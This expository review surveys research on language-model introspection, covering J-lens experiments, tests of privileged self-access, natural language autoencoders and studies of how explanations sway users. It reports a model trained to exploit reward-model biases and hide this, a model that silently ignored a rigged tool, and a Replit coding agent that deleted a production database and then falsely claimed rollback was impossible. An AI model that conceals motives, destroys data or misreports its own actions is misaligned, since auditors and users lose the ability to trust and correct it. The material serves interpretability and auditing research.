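The limit of 25 was measured in the middle layers, where about 25 J-lens vectors typically improve the description of an activation by more than random directions would. Together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Many are near-synonyms, so they represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time, and one or two in any single layer.

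The lens also gives useful readings only between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones mostly predict the next token.

### Swapping what the model reports

In the simplest experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens output just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

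They repeated this with fourteen categories, choosing replacements that were not among the model's ten likeliest answers. The swap moved the replacement into the top five in 88% of trials. But J-lens vectors are defined as directions that make words more likely, so the researchers also built concept vectors without the lens, much as Lindsey did for "bread". They split each vector into its J-space part, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. When both were scaled to the same size, the J-space part succeeded in 59% of trials and the remainder in 5%. When they also held the concept's J-space values at their normal level, so that later layers could not restore the concept there, the remainder had no effect.

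In a small test with seven prompts, the user asked the model to pick an item and not reveal it yet. The item the model later named was usually ranked at or near the top of the lens output while the model was still reading the request. This seems to be better evidence that the model can report on an earlier state than naming a sport it was already about to say.

Injected concepts gave a similar result. When the researchers began Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model normally went on to name "elephant". That word already ranked high in the J-lens at a comma in the user's message. When the researchers injected the J-lens vector for "lightning" at that comma, the model named lightning instead. A seemingly arbitrary guess may therefore sometimes come from something present in the network, although this doesn't explain why "apple" dominated the wrong guesses that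 Lederman and Mahowald collected from other models.

### Steps the model does not write down

The lens also shows intermediate results that appear in neither the question nor the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

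Swapping the intermediate result took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. If the vector for "ant" already contained a little "6", the two swaps should have worked at the same depth. The J-space part again accounted for most of the effect when the researchers represented the intermediate results by another method. Swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they held the J-space values fixed.

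Arithmetic gives the clearest sequence. Opus 4.5 completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" correctly with 49, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5's version of this computation by putting the same number, 63, in different places:

$$21 \to 63:\quad 63 \times 2 + 7 = 133 \qquad\qquad 42 \to 63:\quad 63 + 7 = 70$$

In each case the predicted number became the model's top answer. If the inserted 63 had merely pushed the model towards a particular number, it would have pushed it towards the same number in both swaps. The word "doubled" was also present, and replacing it with "tripled" gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

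### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Some tasks are unaffected by these swaps even though they depend on the same information. In one experiment the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. In another it read text with lines of a fixed width, and they replaced any number in the forties with one in the sixties. These are examples of the results:

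| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Notice an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |
| State the line width in characters | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text with line breaks | About the right width | The same width |

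The pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line width. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all four language tasks, so a concept can be in the J-space without the model using it for the task. The line width appeared only when the model had to state it or work with it. When the model only broke its lines in the right place, the lens showed no numbers.

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Scores hardly changed for multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding answers in a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar and picking the odd one out. Scores for translation, summaries, analogies, simple ciphers and sonnets fell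 well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Scores on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, makes the boundary sound clearer than it is. It lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, but open trivia questions were among the tasks where performance dropped sharply. A model may need less of the J-space to choose a fact from four options than to produce it.

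### A report can match the J-space and miss the computation

After the swap, the model answered that the passage was in French but kept writing in Spanish. The report was grounded in Lindsey's sense because it depended on an internal state, but it was wrong about the information that guided the writing. The network can evidently represent the same fact in two ways and use only one of them when it reports that fact.

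This can also happen without altering the network. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens. A probe for the programming language, restricted to activations outside the J-space, hardly moved, though it responded strongly to real Python code. Imagined changes of tense, part of speech and capitalisation gave the same result. Instructions can change what a model is ready to say about a text while barely changing how the rest of the network represents it.

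It is therefore useful to distinguish *reportable content*, which the model can put into words because it is in the J-space, from *unreportable processing*, which shapes the output without passing through the J-space. What is reportable depends on the task, as the line widths show. Even when content moves into the J-space on request, it may be a second copy, and changing that copy might not affect the process that used the first.

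### What this implies for 36+59

Gurnee and colleagues did not ask a model how it had added two numbers, so applying their findings to Haiku's account is an inference. The closest evidence comes from 4+17, the first step of the longer calculation. The result, 21, was in Sonnet 4.5's J-space, but replacing the J-lens vectors for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect. They conclude that this addition takes place outside the J-space. If 36+59 works the same way, the model could report 95 but little of how it got there.

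That conclusion needs some caution because the lens handles numbers poorly. In another experiment, swaps between countries redirected the model's answers to questions about capitals, languages and the like in 42 of 48 trials. On questions about numerical relations, swaps between numbers did so in none of 48 trials at normal strength. Either the model works with small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them inside it in a form that the vectors for single number tokens don't capture.

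The rough sum is the part of Haiku's circuit most likely to be reportable. When the researchers told a model to count characters silently, the lens showed "forty" for a line of 40, along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty", so an approximate quantity can appear as a cluster of neighbouring numbers. The 21 in the longer calculation also came with "twent", 26 and 29. That would fit an estimate whose last digit was still undecided, though Gurnee and colleagues attribute such near-misses to their method catching a number before it has fully formed. However, the model in the character test was told to count, and an estimate that only serves to produce 95 might stay outside the J-space, as the line width did when the model used it only for line breaks.

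The last digit is harder to judge. "Ends in 5" has no token of its own, but the ten numbers from 5 to 95 that end in 5 would fit within the limit of 25 vectors. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a feature for sums ending in 95 and found two sets of numbers, those ending in 5 and those whose last two digits are close to 95. The lens can thus express a last digit as a pattern over whole numbers. No one has tested whether a model could turn that pattern into the statement "I knew it ended in 5".

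A model is less likely to be able to put the lookup step into words than the other two. The lookup links 6 and 9 to a final digit of 5, and a list of active words can't show that one of them led to another. Some operations have names in the J-space, such as "doubled", but the name doesn't show how the network carries out the operation. A model could correctly report that it had doubled 21 and still give a false account of how it multiplies.

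The timing of the question also matters. In experiments where a question brought a property of a text into the J-space, the question came before the text, whereas a user asks how the model added only after it has answered. Later passes can still look up the activations at the equals sign, but the attention heads that seem best suited to carrying reportable content preferentially carry content from the J-space. Switching off these heads, which make up 1% of those in the relevant layers, reduced the rate at which the model named injected concepts from 54% to 9%. An estimate that stayed outside the J-space during the addition might therefore be hard for the model to recover when it explains its answer.

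Researchers could test this directly by reading the lens at the equals sign and looking for "ninety" or nearby numbers. If they found them, they could replace them with a different estimate, then ask the model whether it had estimated first and what its estimate was.

### Objections and outside checks

Some of the findings are unsurprising because the J-space is defined by what a model may say. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a link between the lens and verbal reports follows from how they built the lens. In the two-step questions, they selected the vector for "ant" for its effect on the word "ant", not on "6", so this objection does not apply. But using the lens to confirm a model's explanation would be circular. Just before a model writes "carried the 1", "carried" will rank high in the lens simply because the model is about to write it.

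A second circularity concerns the tasks called automatic. The researchers suggest that automatic processing in a model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, automatic tasks bypass the J-space whatever the experiments show. The researchers also say they can't predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space, so their account doesn't yet explain why plain addition doesn't.

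A more practical limit is that the lens covers only single tokens. It shows "photosynthesis" only as "phot", and no token means "add seven" the way "doubled" means "multiply by two". Gurnee and colleagues built a second lens for about 12,700 whole words by averaging activations from passages that lead up to each word. Using it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven inside the model changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But this lens tends to show the answer instead of the steps before it. Neither lens shows how concepts relate. In the graph of the arithmetic problem, most of the influence on the answer came from outside the J-space.

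Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study, including Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory behind it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but question how closely the J-space parallels the human workspace. The human workspace admits content in an all-or-nothing way and keeps it active through feedback loops. They think all-or-nothing admission has not yet been fully shown for the J-space, and that feedback loops are largely absent from a network that runs in one direction. They had discussed drafts with Lindsey, and some of the study's later experiments respond to their questions.

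Dehaene and Naccache write that people can introspect, but mostly on slow, step-by-step computations. They suspect a similar limit in the J-space and cite Haiku's account of its addition, though they say the evidence is still insufficient. The Haiku study came before the lens, so it can't show whether the estimate was missing from the J-space or was present but unreported.

All the percentages from Gurnee and colleagues come from Claude models, whose weights are not public, but other research offers some support. Li and colleagues had already used the logit lens to find the unspoken middle step of two-step questions, and changed answers by altering that step. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the new findings on an open-weight model for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*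 (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has also released code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia offers it for open models, so outside researchers could look for the estimate in 36+59.

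## Whether models know more about themselves than outsiders do

A model that can describe some of its internal contents might be able to tell people things about itself that they couldn't learn from its inputs and outputs. Researchers call this advantage *privileged access*, and Barez and colleagues list it among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability. If a model lacks privileged access, a user could learn just as much about how it reached an answer by asking a different model.

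### How to test for privileged access

Researchers compare a model with an outsider, usually another language model, that has the same evidence. If $s(N \to M)$ is the accuracy of model $N$'s statements about model $M$, then $M$ has privileged access to some fact about itself when

$$s(M \to M) > s(N \to M)$$

for every outsider $N$ that has seen the same text and the same training examples. In practice, researchers can try only a few outsiders.

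A model's predictions about itself show special knowledge only if they are more accurate than outsiders' predictions. A model may correctly predict that it would answer "Paris" if asked for the capital of France, but any capable model could predict that. If a model correctly predicts 80% of its own answers to harder questions, and another model that has studied a record of those answers also gets 80%, the self-predictions are useful but show no special knowledge. A model that gets 40% right where outsiders get 30% does have an advantage, even though most of its predictions are wrong.

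Researchers should also run the comparison in both directions, because one model may be better at describing models in general. If each model describes itself better than the other model describes it, general ability can't explain both results.

Passing the test doesn't show where a model's advantage comes from. The model might recall a fact about itself that it learned in training, rerun the task internally and report the result, or read the states left by the computation it is describing. Only reading those states would give a grounded account of a procedure. Rerunning 36+59, for example, produces 95 again but doesn't show how the model got that answer.

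### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to predict how they would respond to hypothetical prompts, for example whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. The researchers also trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from examples of it. The first model still predicted itself better, and its predictions remained accurate after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan note that the advantage was small and held only for short tasks.

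Rerunning could explain this result. A model can form its answer internally and then report whether that answer favours the short term, while an outsider that tries this will form its own answer. This gives the model a real advantage in predicting what it would say, but not in explaining how it would arrive at it.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) did not find that models know more about themselves than outsiders do. They tested 21 open models without training them to predict themselves. They asked each model whether sentences were grammatical, and also measured how probable it found grammatical sentences compared with ungrammatical versions. Both methods gave accurate judgements about grammar, but a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than a nearly identical model's answers did.

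That is a much stricter comparison than Binder and colleagues made, and perhaps too strict. A nearly identical model given the same sentence will compute nearly the same internal states, so the two models would score about the same even if each could read its own states perfectly. The result shows that the answers contained nothing specific to one model, but not that they were independent of its internal states.

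Concept injection avoids this problem, because an identical copy of the model that sees only the transcript has no way to detect the injection.

### Can a model tell its own temperature?

Another dispute about the right standard concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks from a model's candidate tokens. If $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the program picks that token with probability

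$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

When two tokens' scores differ by 2, the program is about 55 times as likely to pick the higher-scoring one as the other at a temperature of 0.5, and about 4 times as likely at 1.5.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote of hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". These examples are illustrative, and the model was not always right. When they simply asked it to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one.

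They count the correct answers as introspection in a "lightweight" sense. Under their definition, a report must accurately describe an internal state or mechanism that helps cause the report. Here the temperature affects the sentence, and the sentence leads the model to its answer.

Anyone who reads the two elephant sentences can make the same judgement, though. Comșa and Shanahan point out that another model could take over a conversation and act as if it had written the earlier turns, which is partly why they asked for the sentence and the judgement in a single response. But this doesn't give Gemini any extra evidence, because an outsider could still read the sentence and judge it. The example would also fail Lindsey's requirement that a report not depend on text the model has already written.

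Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same or less computation. In their experiments with temperature, models could appear to introspect by the lightweight standard and still fail the stricter one.

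A model could pass this test in principle. The program applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the activations from that forward pass don't contain the setting. But the model does compute a probability for every token, and a series of chosen tokens with low probabilities would point to a high temperature. An outsider with different probabilities would have to guess which tokens were unlikely for the model. Gemini's explanations mentioned only the style of the sentence, which an outsider can judge equally well.

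### Stating preferences that no one could guess

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that common sense could not reveal. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between flats, loans, holidays and other options according to randomly generated weights. If $x_i$ describes an option's attribute $i$, such as how quiet a flat is, the preferred option is the one with the higher value of

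$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

The models could then state the weights $w_i$ with some accuracy. Training the models on correct statements made them more accurate, and the improvement extended to decisions the researchers had not taught them to make. In the later study by Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, Qwen3-32B also stated such weights accurately, without that extra training.

Whether a model like this has privileged access depends on what the outsider can see. An outsider with no record of the model's choices could only guess at random weights, but one who had seen a few hundred choices could estimate them statistically, and might well state them more accurately than the model does.

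The models may be recalling the weights rather than observing them at work. Training a model to choose quiet flats may also teach it something like "this buyer values quiet". It could then state that fact without monitoring any decision, much as a person can say they prefer aisle seats without thinking of a particular flight. Recall is the more likely explanation in the study by Atkinson and colleagues, because the model stated its weights in a separate conversation, where it had no decision under way to observe. The overlap they found between choosing and reporting connects the reports to what drives the choices, but the choices and reports could both draw on the same stored fact.

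In either case, the stated weights don't show how the model combines the attributes, or whether it computes a weighted sum at all.

### Training a model to describe its own features

Li and colleagues studied computations that models already performed, rather than preferences that researchers had added. They trained models to describe these computations in words, using the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers. The *target* is the model under study, and the *explainer* is the model that learns to describe it. An explainer may start as a copy of the target or as a different model.

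For questions about features, the training works like this:

1. Take a feature of the target that already has a written label, such as "city names".
2. Insert the feature's vector into the explainer where the vector for a word would normally go.
3. Ask the explainer what the feature means, and train it to produce the label.
4. Test it on features that were not in the training data.

When the explainer's activations have a different size or use different coordinates, the researchers also train a conversion between the two.

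The table shows how well different explainers described Llama 3.1 8B. For the first score, a language model compared the explainers' descriptions of 1,550 new features with the existing labels. For the second, the explainers described whole activation vectors, which they had not seen in training. This score measures how well each description predicts where in a text Llama's activations align with that vector. A perfect score on either measure is 100.

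| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with aligned activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five tries | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The target did better than the much larger Llama 70B and better than Qwen, especially on whole activations. But its two close relatives matched it on new features, and Llama 3 8B also matched it on whole activations. When Gemma 2 9B was the target, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1, compared with 43.5 for the target itself and 34.5 for Llama.

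Li and colleagues conclude that a model and its variants explain that model best, and they attribute this to similar activations. On one measure, Llama 3 8B's activations were 96.6% similar to the target's, while Qwen's were 0.1% similar. When the researchers aligned Llama 70B's activations with the target's before training, its score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8.

This looks more like an effect of shared internal representations than like self-knowledge. An explainer that already uses the target's representations needs less training to put them into words, and a related model with almost the same representations has almost the same advantage. Llama needed less data than Qwen to approach its final scores, which supports this explanation. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

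The scores probably understate how good the descriptions are, because many of the labels are poor. For example, one feature responds to phrases such as "rather than", but its label describes technical terms. The trained explainer correctly described the feature as marking comparisons or contrasts. When Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero, they attributed only about 27% to plain mistakes by the explainer.

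### Predicting the effects of a change

The other two kinds of question are about what would happen if the target's activations or input changed. In activation patching, the target might read "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to say whether the answer changes, and to what. In input ablation, the target answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint, and the explainer has to say what the target would answer without the hint.

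Li and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if both parts were right:

| Question | Target | Target explains itself | Other model explains it | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched activation | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Patched activation | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Removed hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

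Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, so general ability can't account for the pattern. However, these tests compared each target with only one outsider, and they did not include the closely related models that had tied with the target on features.

The advantage on patching depends little on access to the inserted activation. Access added about four percentage points for Qwen and three for Llama, and Qwen trained without it still scored 59.9%, more than Llama scored with it. An explainer can learn a lot from the position of the patch. In Llama's training data, patches at one kind of position changed the answer in all 1,339 examples. It may also help that the explainer tends to give the same answers as the target.

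A model could predict its answer without a hint by rerunning, which here means ignoring the hint and answering the question again. An outsider who tries this will sometimes get a different answer. Models don't seem to rerun by default, since the untrained Qwen said that its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen hints that changed it about half the time. Training can evidently teach a model to make this prediction, but the model could learn to do so without ever examining how the hint affected it.

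Training changes the explainer's weights but not the target's, so the explainer becomes an altered copy of the model it describes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. If a developer released the explainer, its explanations would describe the original model, and someone would have to check that they still applied to the explainer itself. Ferrara's model was also an altered copy, fine-tuned to report changes to its own activations.

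### Translating activations into text

Li and colleagues needed correct answers to train on. Anthropic has developed a method that does without them, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, consists of two altered copies of a model. The *verbalizer* turns an activation vector $h$ into a text $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor*, $R$, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average squared error

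$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

so the verbalizer does well if its text lets the reconstructor recover the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. So the researchers first train both copies on summaries of the text that led up to each activation, and penalise the verbalizer for straying too far from that style. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that it describes what the activation contains.

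The texts contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentioned. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about general topics were right about 64% of the time, but specific quotes and numbers only 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, whereas Chen's *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increase. Researchers can check such claims against the input text, but they have no similar way to check what the verbalizer writes about the model's reasoning.

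### Whether a translator adds anything to the transcript

An NLA reads a model's activations, so the natural comparison is with an outsider who reads only the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLA texts reveal information that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation. They concede that a language model with the full input would probably score high on all five of their tests. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found a similar problem with earlier translators: models could pass the usual benchmarks without seeing any activations, and the descriptions often reflected the translator's knowledge rather than the target's. On tasks like these, researchers have not shown that reading activations works better than reading the transcript.

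NLAs seem more useful when the transcript contains few clues. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a user who had written in English. The NLA texts referred to Russian well before the reply, and before the user's message mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, with the prompt translated into English but the response left in its original language. They then found such examples in the data.

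The hardest test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this. Another model, the auditor, had to find the cause of the trained model's behaviour. According to The Decoder, auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% of runs, while auditors that relied on conversation or features almost never did.

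That is a real but modest advantage over outsiders. But the NLA started as a copy of the dishonest model, which had been trained on documents describing the biases, so the verbalizer could have supplied the explanation from stored knowledge. However, an NLA that read a later layer did not mention reward models, although it often mentioned particular biases. If stored knowledge were the whole explanation, the choice of layer shouldn't have mattered so much. Starting an NLA from a model that had never been trained on the documents would be a more direct test.

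### From single facts to a procedure

In one case from the same study, the NLA texts came close to a correct account of a procedure with several steps. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Opus answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and later returned to that result.

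An attribution graph supported this explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus read the problem. When it answered, it drew on both the tool's result and, more strongly, its own earlier one.

The account gives two steps in the right order but doesn't explain how Opus calculated 491. The researchers also had to assemble it from texts about different tokens, and Opus gave no such account in its reply. Each of these NLAs reads only one layer, so it would miss much of what happens within a single forward pass, where Haiku's estimate and last digit develop over several layers.

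In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have since extended NLAs to use several layers and positions, and reduced the number of false claims. Their tests include recognising that a hint misled a model and catching a fabrication that the model did not admit. Performance on every test improved early in training, but further training made some results worse. These tests concern what influenced a model or what it knew, and don't require an account of how it carried out a calculation.

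The self-explanation studies also don't ask models to describe a whole procedure. Binder and colleagues asked about properties of an answer, Plunkett and colleagues about weights, and Li and colleagues about one feature, one patch or one hint at a time. Researchers could extend the patching questions by training a model on the effects of many changes to its addition circuits, then asking about changes it had not seen. For 36+59, they might ask what would happen to the answer if the last-digit path failed, and whether the estimate would stay intact. A model that answered a series of such questions correctly would have described which steps depended on which. To show privileged access, it would also have to do better than an outsider trained on the same experiments.

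## Accounts offered to users, auditors and regulators as explanations

A user deciding whether to act on a model's answer wants to know if it is right. An auditor wants to know what caused the answer, including any unmentioned causes. A person turned down by a bank or an employer wants to know which facts counted against them, so they can correct a mistake, change something or object. Few people who read a model's account of its answer need a description of its circuits.

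One account rarely meets the needs of a user, an auditor and a rejected applicant. A faithful account of how the model reached its answer would help the auditor, but the user could still be left with a wrong answer. A good argument for the answer can help the user even if it is unfaithful, but the applicant needs a true statement about the decision.

### How explanations change a user's judgement

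Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time, and then gave their own. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

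In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people to judge answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one of four kinds of explanation: R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

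The table shows how often people accepted the model's right and wrong answers. The last column gives the difference between the two rates, a rough measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

| Study | What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
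| Kim and colleagues | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | +6.2 |
| Palod and colleagues | Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | +21.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% | +15.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | +16.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | +20.8 |

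In the study by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the answer was right and had no sources, explanations also reduced the share of people who said they would ask a follow-up question from 71.4% to 28.2%. Sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by ten points, although people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. The figures in the first two rows are negative because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly.

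Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in ways that revealed the error, and people relied less on those answers. For example, the explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, so Brazil's share was about half.

Palod and colleagues tested whether different kinds of explanation help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their study can't rank the kinds reliably. They conclude that only arguments on both sides help, and that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. However, people who read the chain of thought did as well as those who read both sides, and every group given an explanation did better than the group without one. Each group also made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so gaps of about seven points would be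 common by chance.

In a larger experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge from short profiles whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three groups in four also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but no style of explanation made them more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

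Longer explanations can also raise people's confidence in an answer without helping them judge whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants estimated the probability that a model's answer was right. They were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when the model gave only a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better with long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with bare statements (0.57).

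The models' own probabilities for their answers separated correct answers from incorrect ones much better than people did after reading the models' ordinary explanations, with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78 against 0.59 to 0.60. So the networks contained information about their reliability that was missing from the explanations. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure") matched the model's probability, people's estimates of whether the model was right improved, though their own answers to the questions did not. An accurate statement of confidence may therefore be more useful to a user than an account of the method.

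People also respond to arguments on matters they could judge for themselves. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human plausibility ratings for answers to common-sense questions. On average, ratings rose when a model argued for an answer and fell when the model argued against it.

### When a justification passes for a process account

Most of the explanations in these experiments did not describe how the model reached its answer. Kim and colleagues generated theirs by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend, and they define an explanation as support for an answer, without assuming that it describes the model's process. Readers don't always distinguish such support from a description of the process. One participant complained that one-sentence answers "did not explain how Theta arrived at its conclusion", though the longer ones didn't explain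 that either.

To measure this confusion, Palod and colleagues asked participants after each problem whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1 had written the chains of thought on its way to the answers. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so the explanations that people most often found helpful had the least connection to how the answers were computed.

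That sense of understanding also affected their decisions. People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the chain of thought helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. They judged the answer correctly less often when they found the chain of thought helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). The problems in the two cases may also differ, since a confused chain of thought is itself a sign of a wrong answer.

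None of these studies compared faithful accounts with unfaithful ones. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Sharma and colleagues that came close to making that comparison. In it, people who saw one response at a time found responses with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

A false account can mislead someone about what a system did, as well as about why it gave an answer. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his production database. It then told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the data. Lemkin publicly reported that the rollback had in fact worked. He could check the agent's account against the database, but there is no comparable record for checking whether a model rejected someone because of their income.

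### What auditors can use

For an auditor, the main problem with a process account is that it may leave out causes of the answer. The hint studies showed that models often omit influences, especially from the reply, so an auditor should also read the chain of thought where it is available. A model may also omit a cause because it was trained to, as with Marks and colleagues' model, which its developers had trained to hide its motives.

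Developers have had trouble measuring whether models' accounts of their reasoning are faithful. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues, who quote this statement, argue that the usual tests become less useful as models improve, because capable models stop falling for planted hints and stop making the reasoning errors that the tests detect. However, users' suggestions still changed the answers of the frontier models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

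Accounts can still give an auditor leads. An auditor testing an application with 20 details could change any one of them, or any of 190 pairs, and if the model's account cites income, the auditor can start there. Herrewijnen and colleagues also see a role for accounts in auditing and debugging systems that make decisions on their own, but they want safeguards such as a separate verification step. They consider accounts alone insufficient when the stakes are high.

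Auditors' access to a model also limits which claims they can test. A bank that rents a model over the internet can test claims about influence, but it usually won't have the activations needed to test claims about content or procedure.

### What the law requires an explanation to contain

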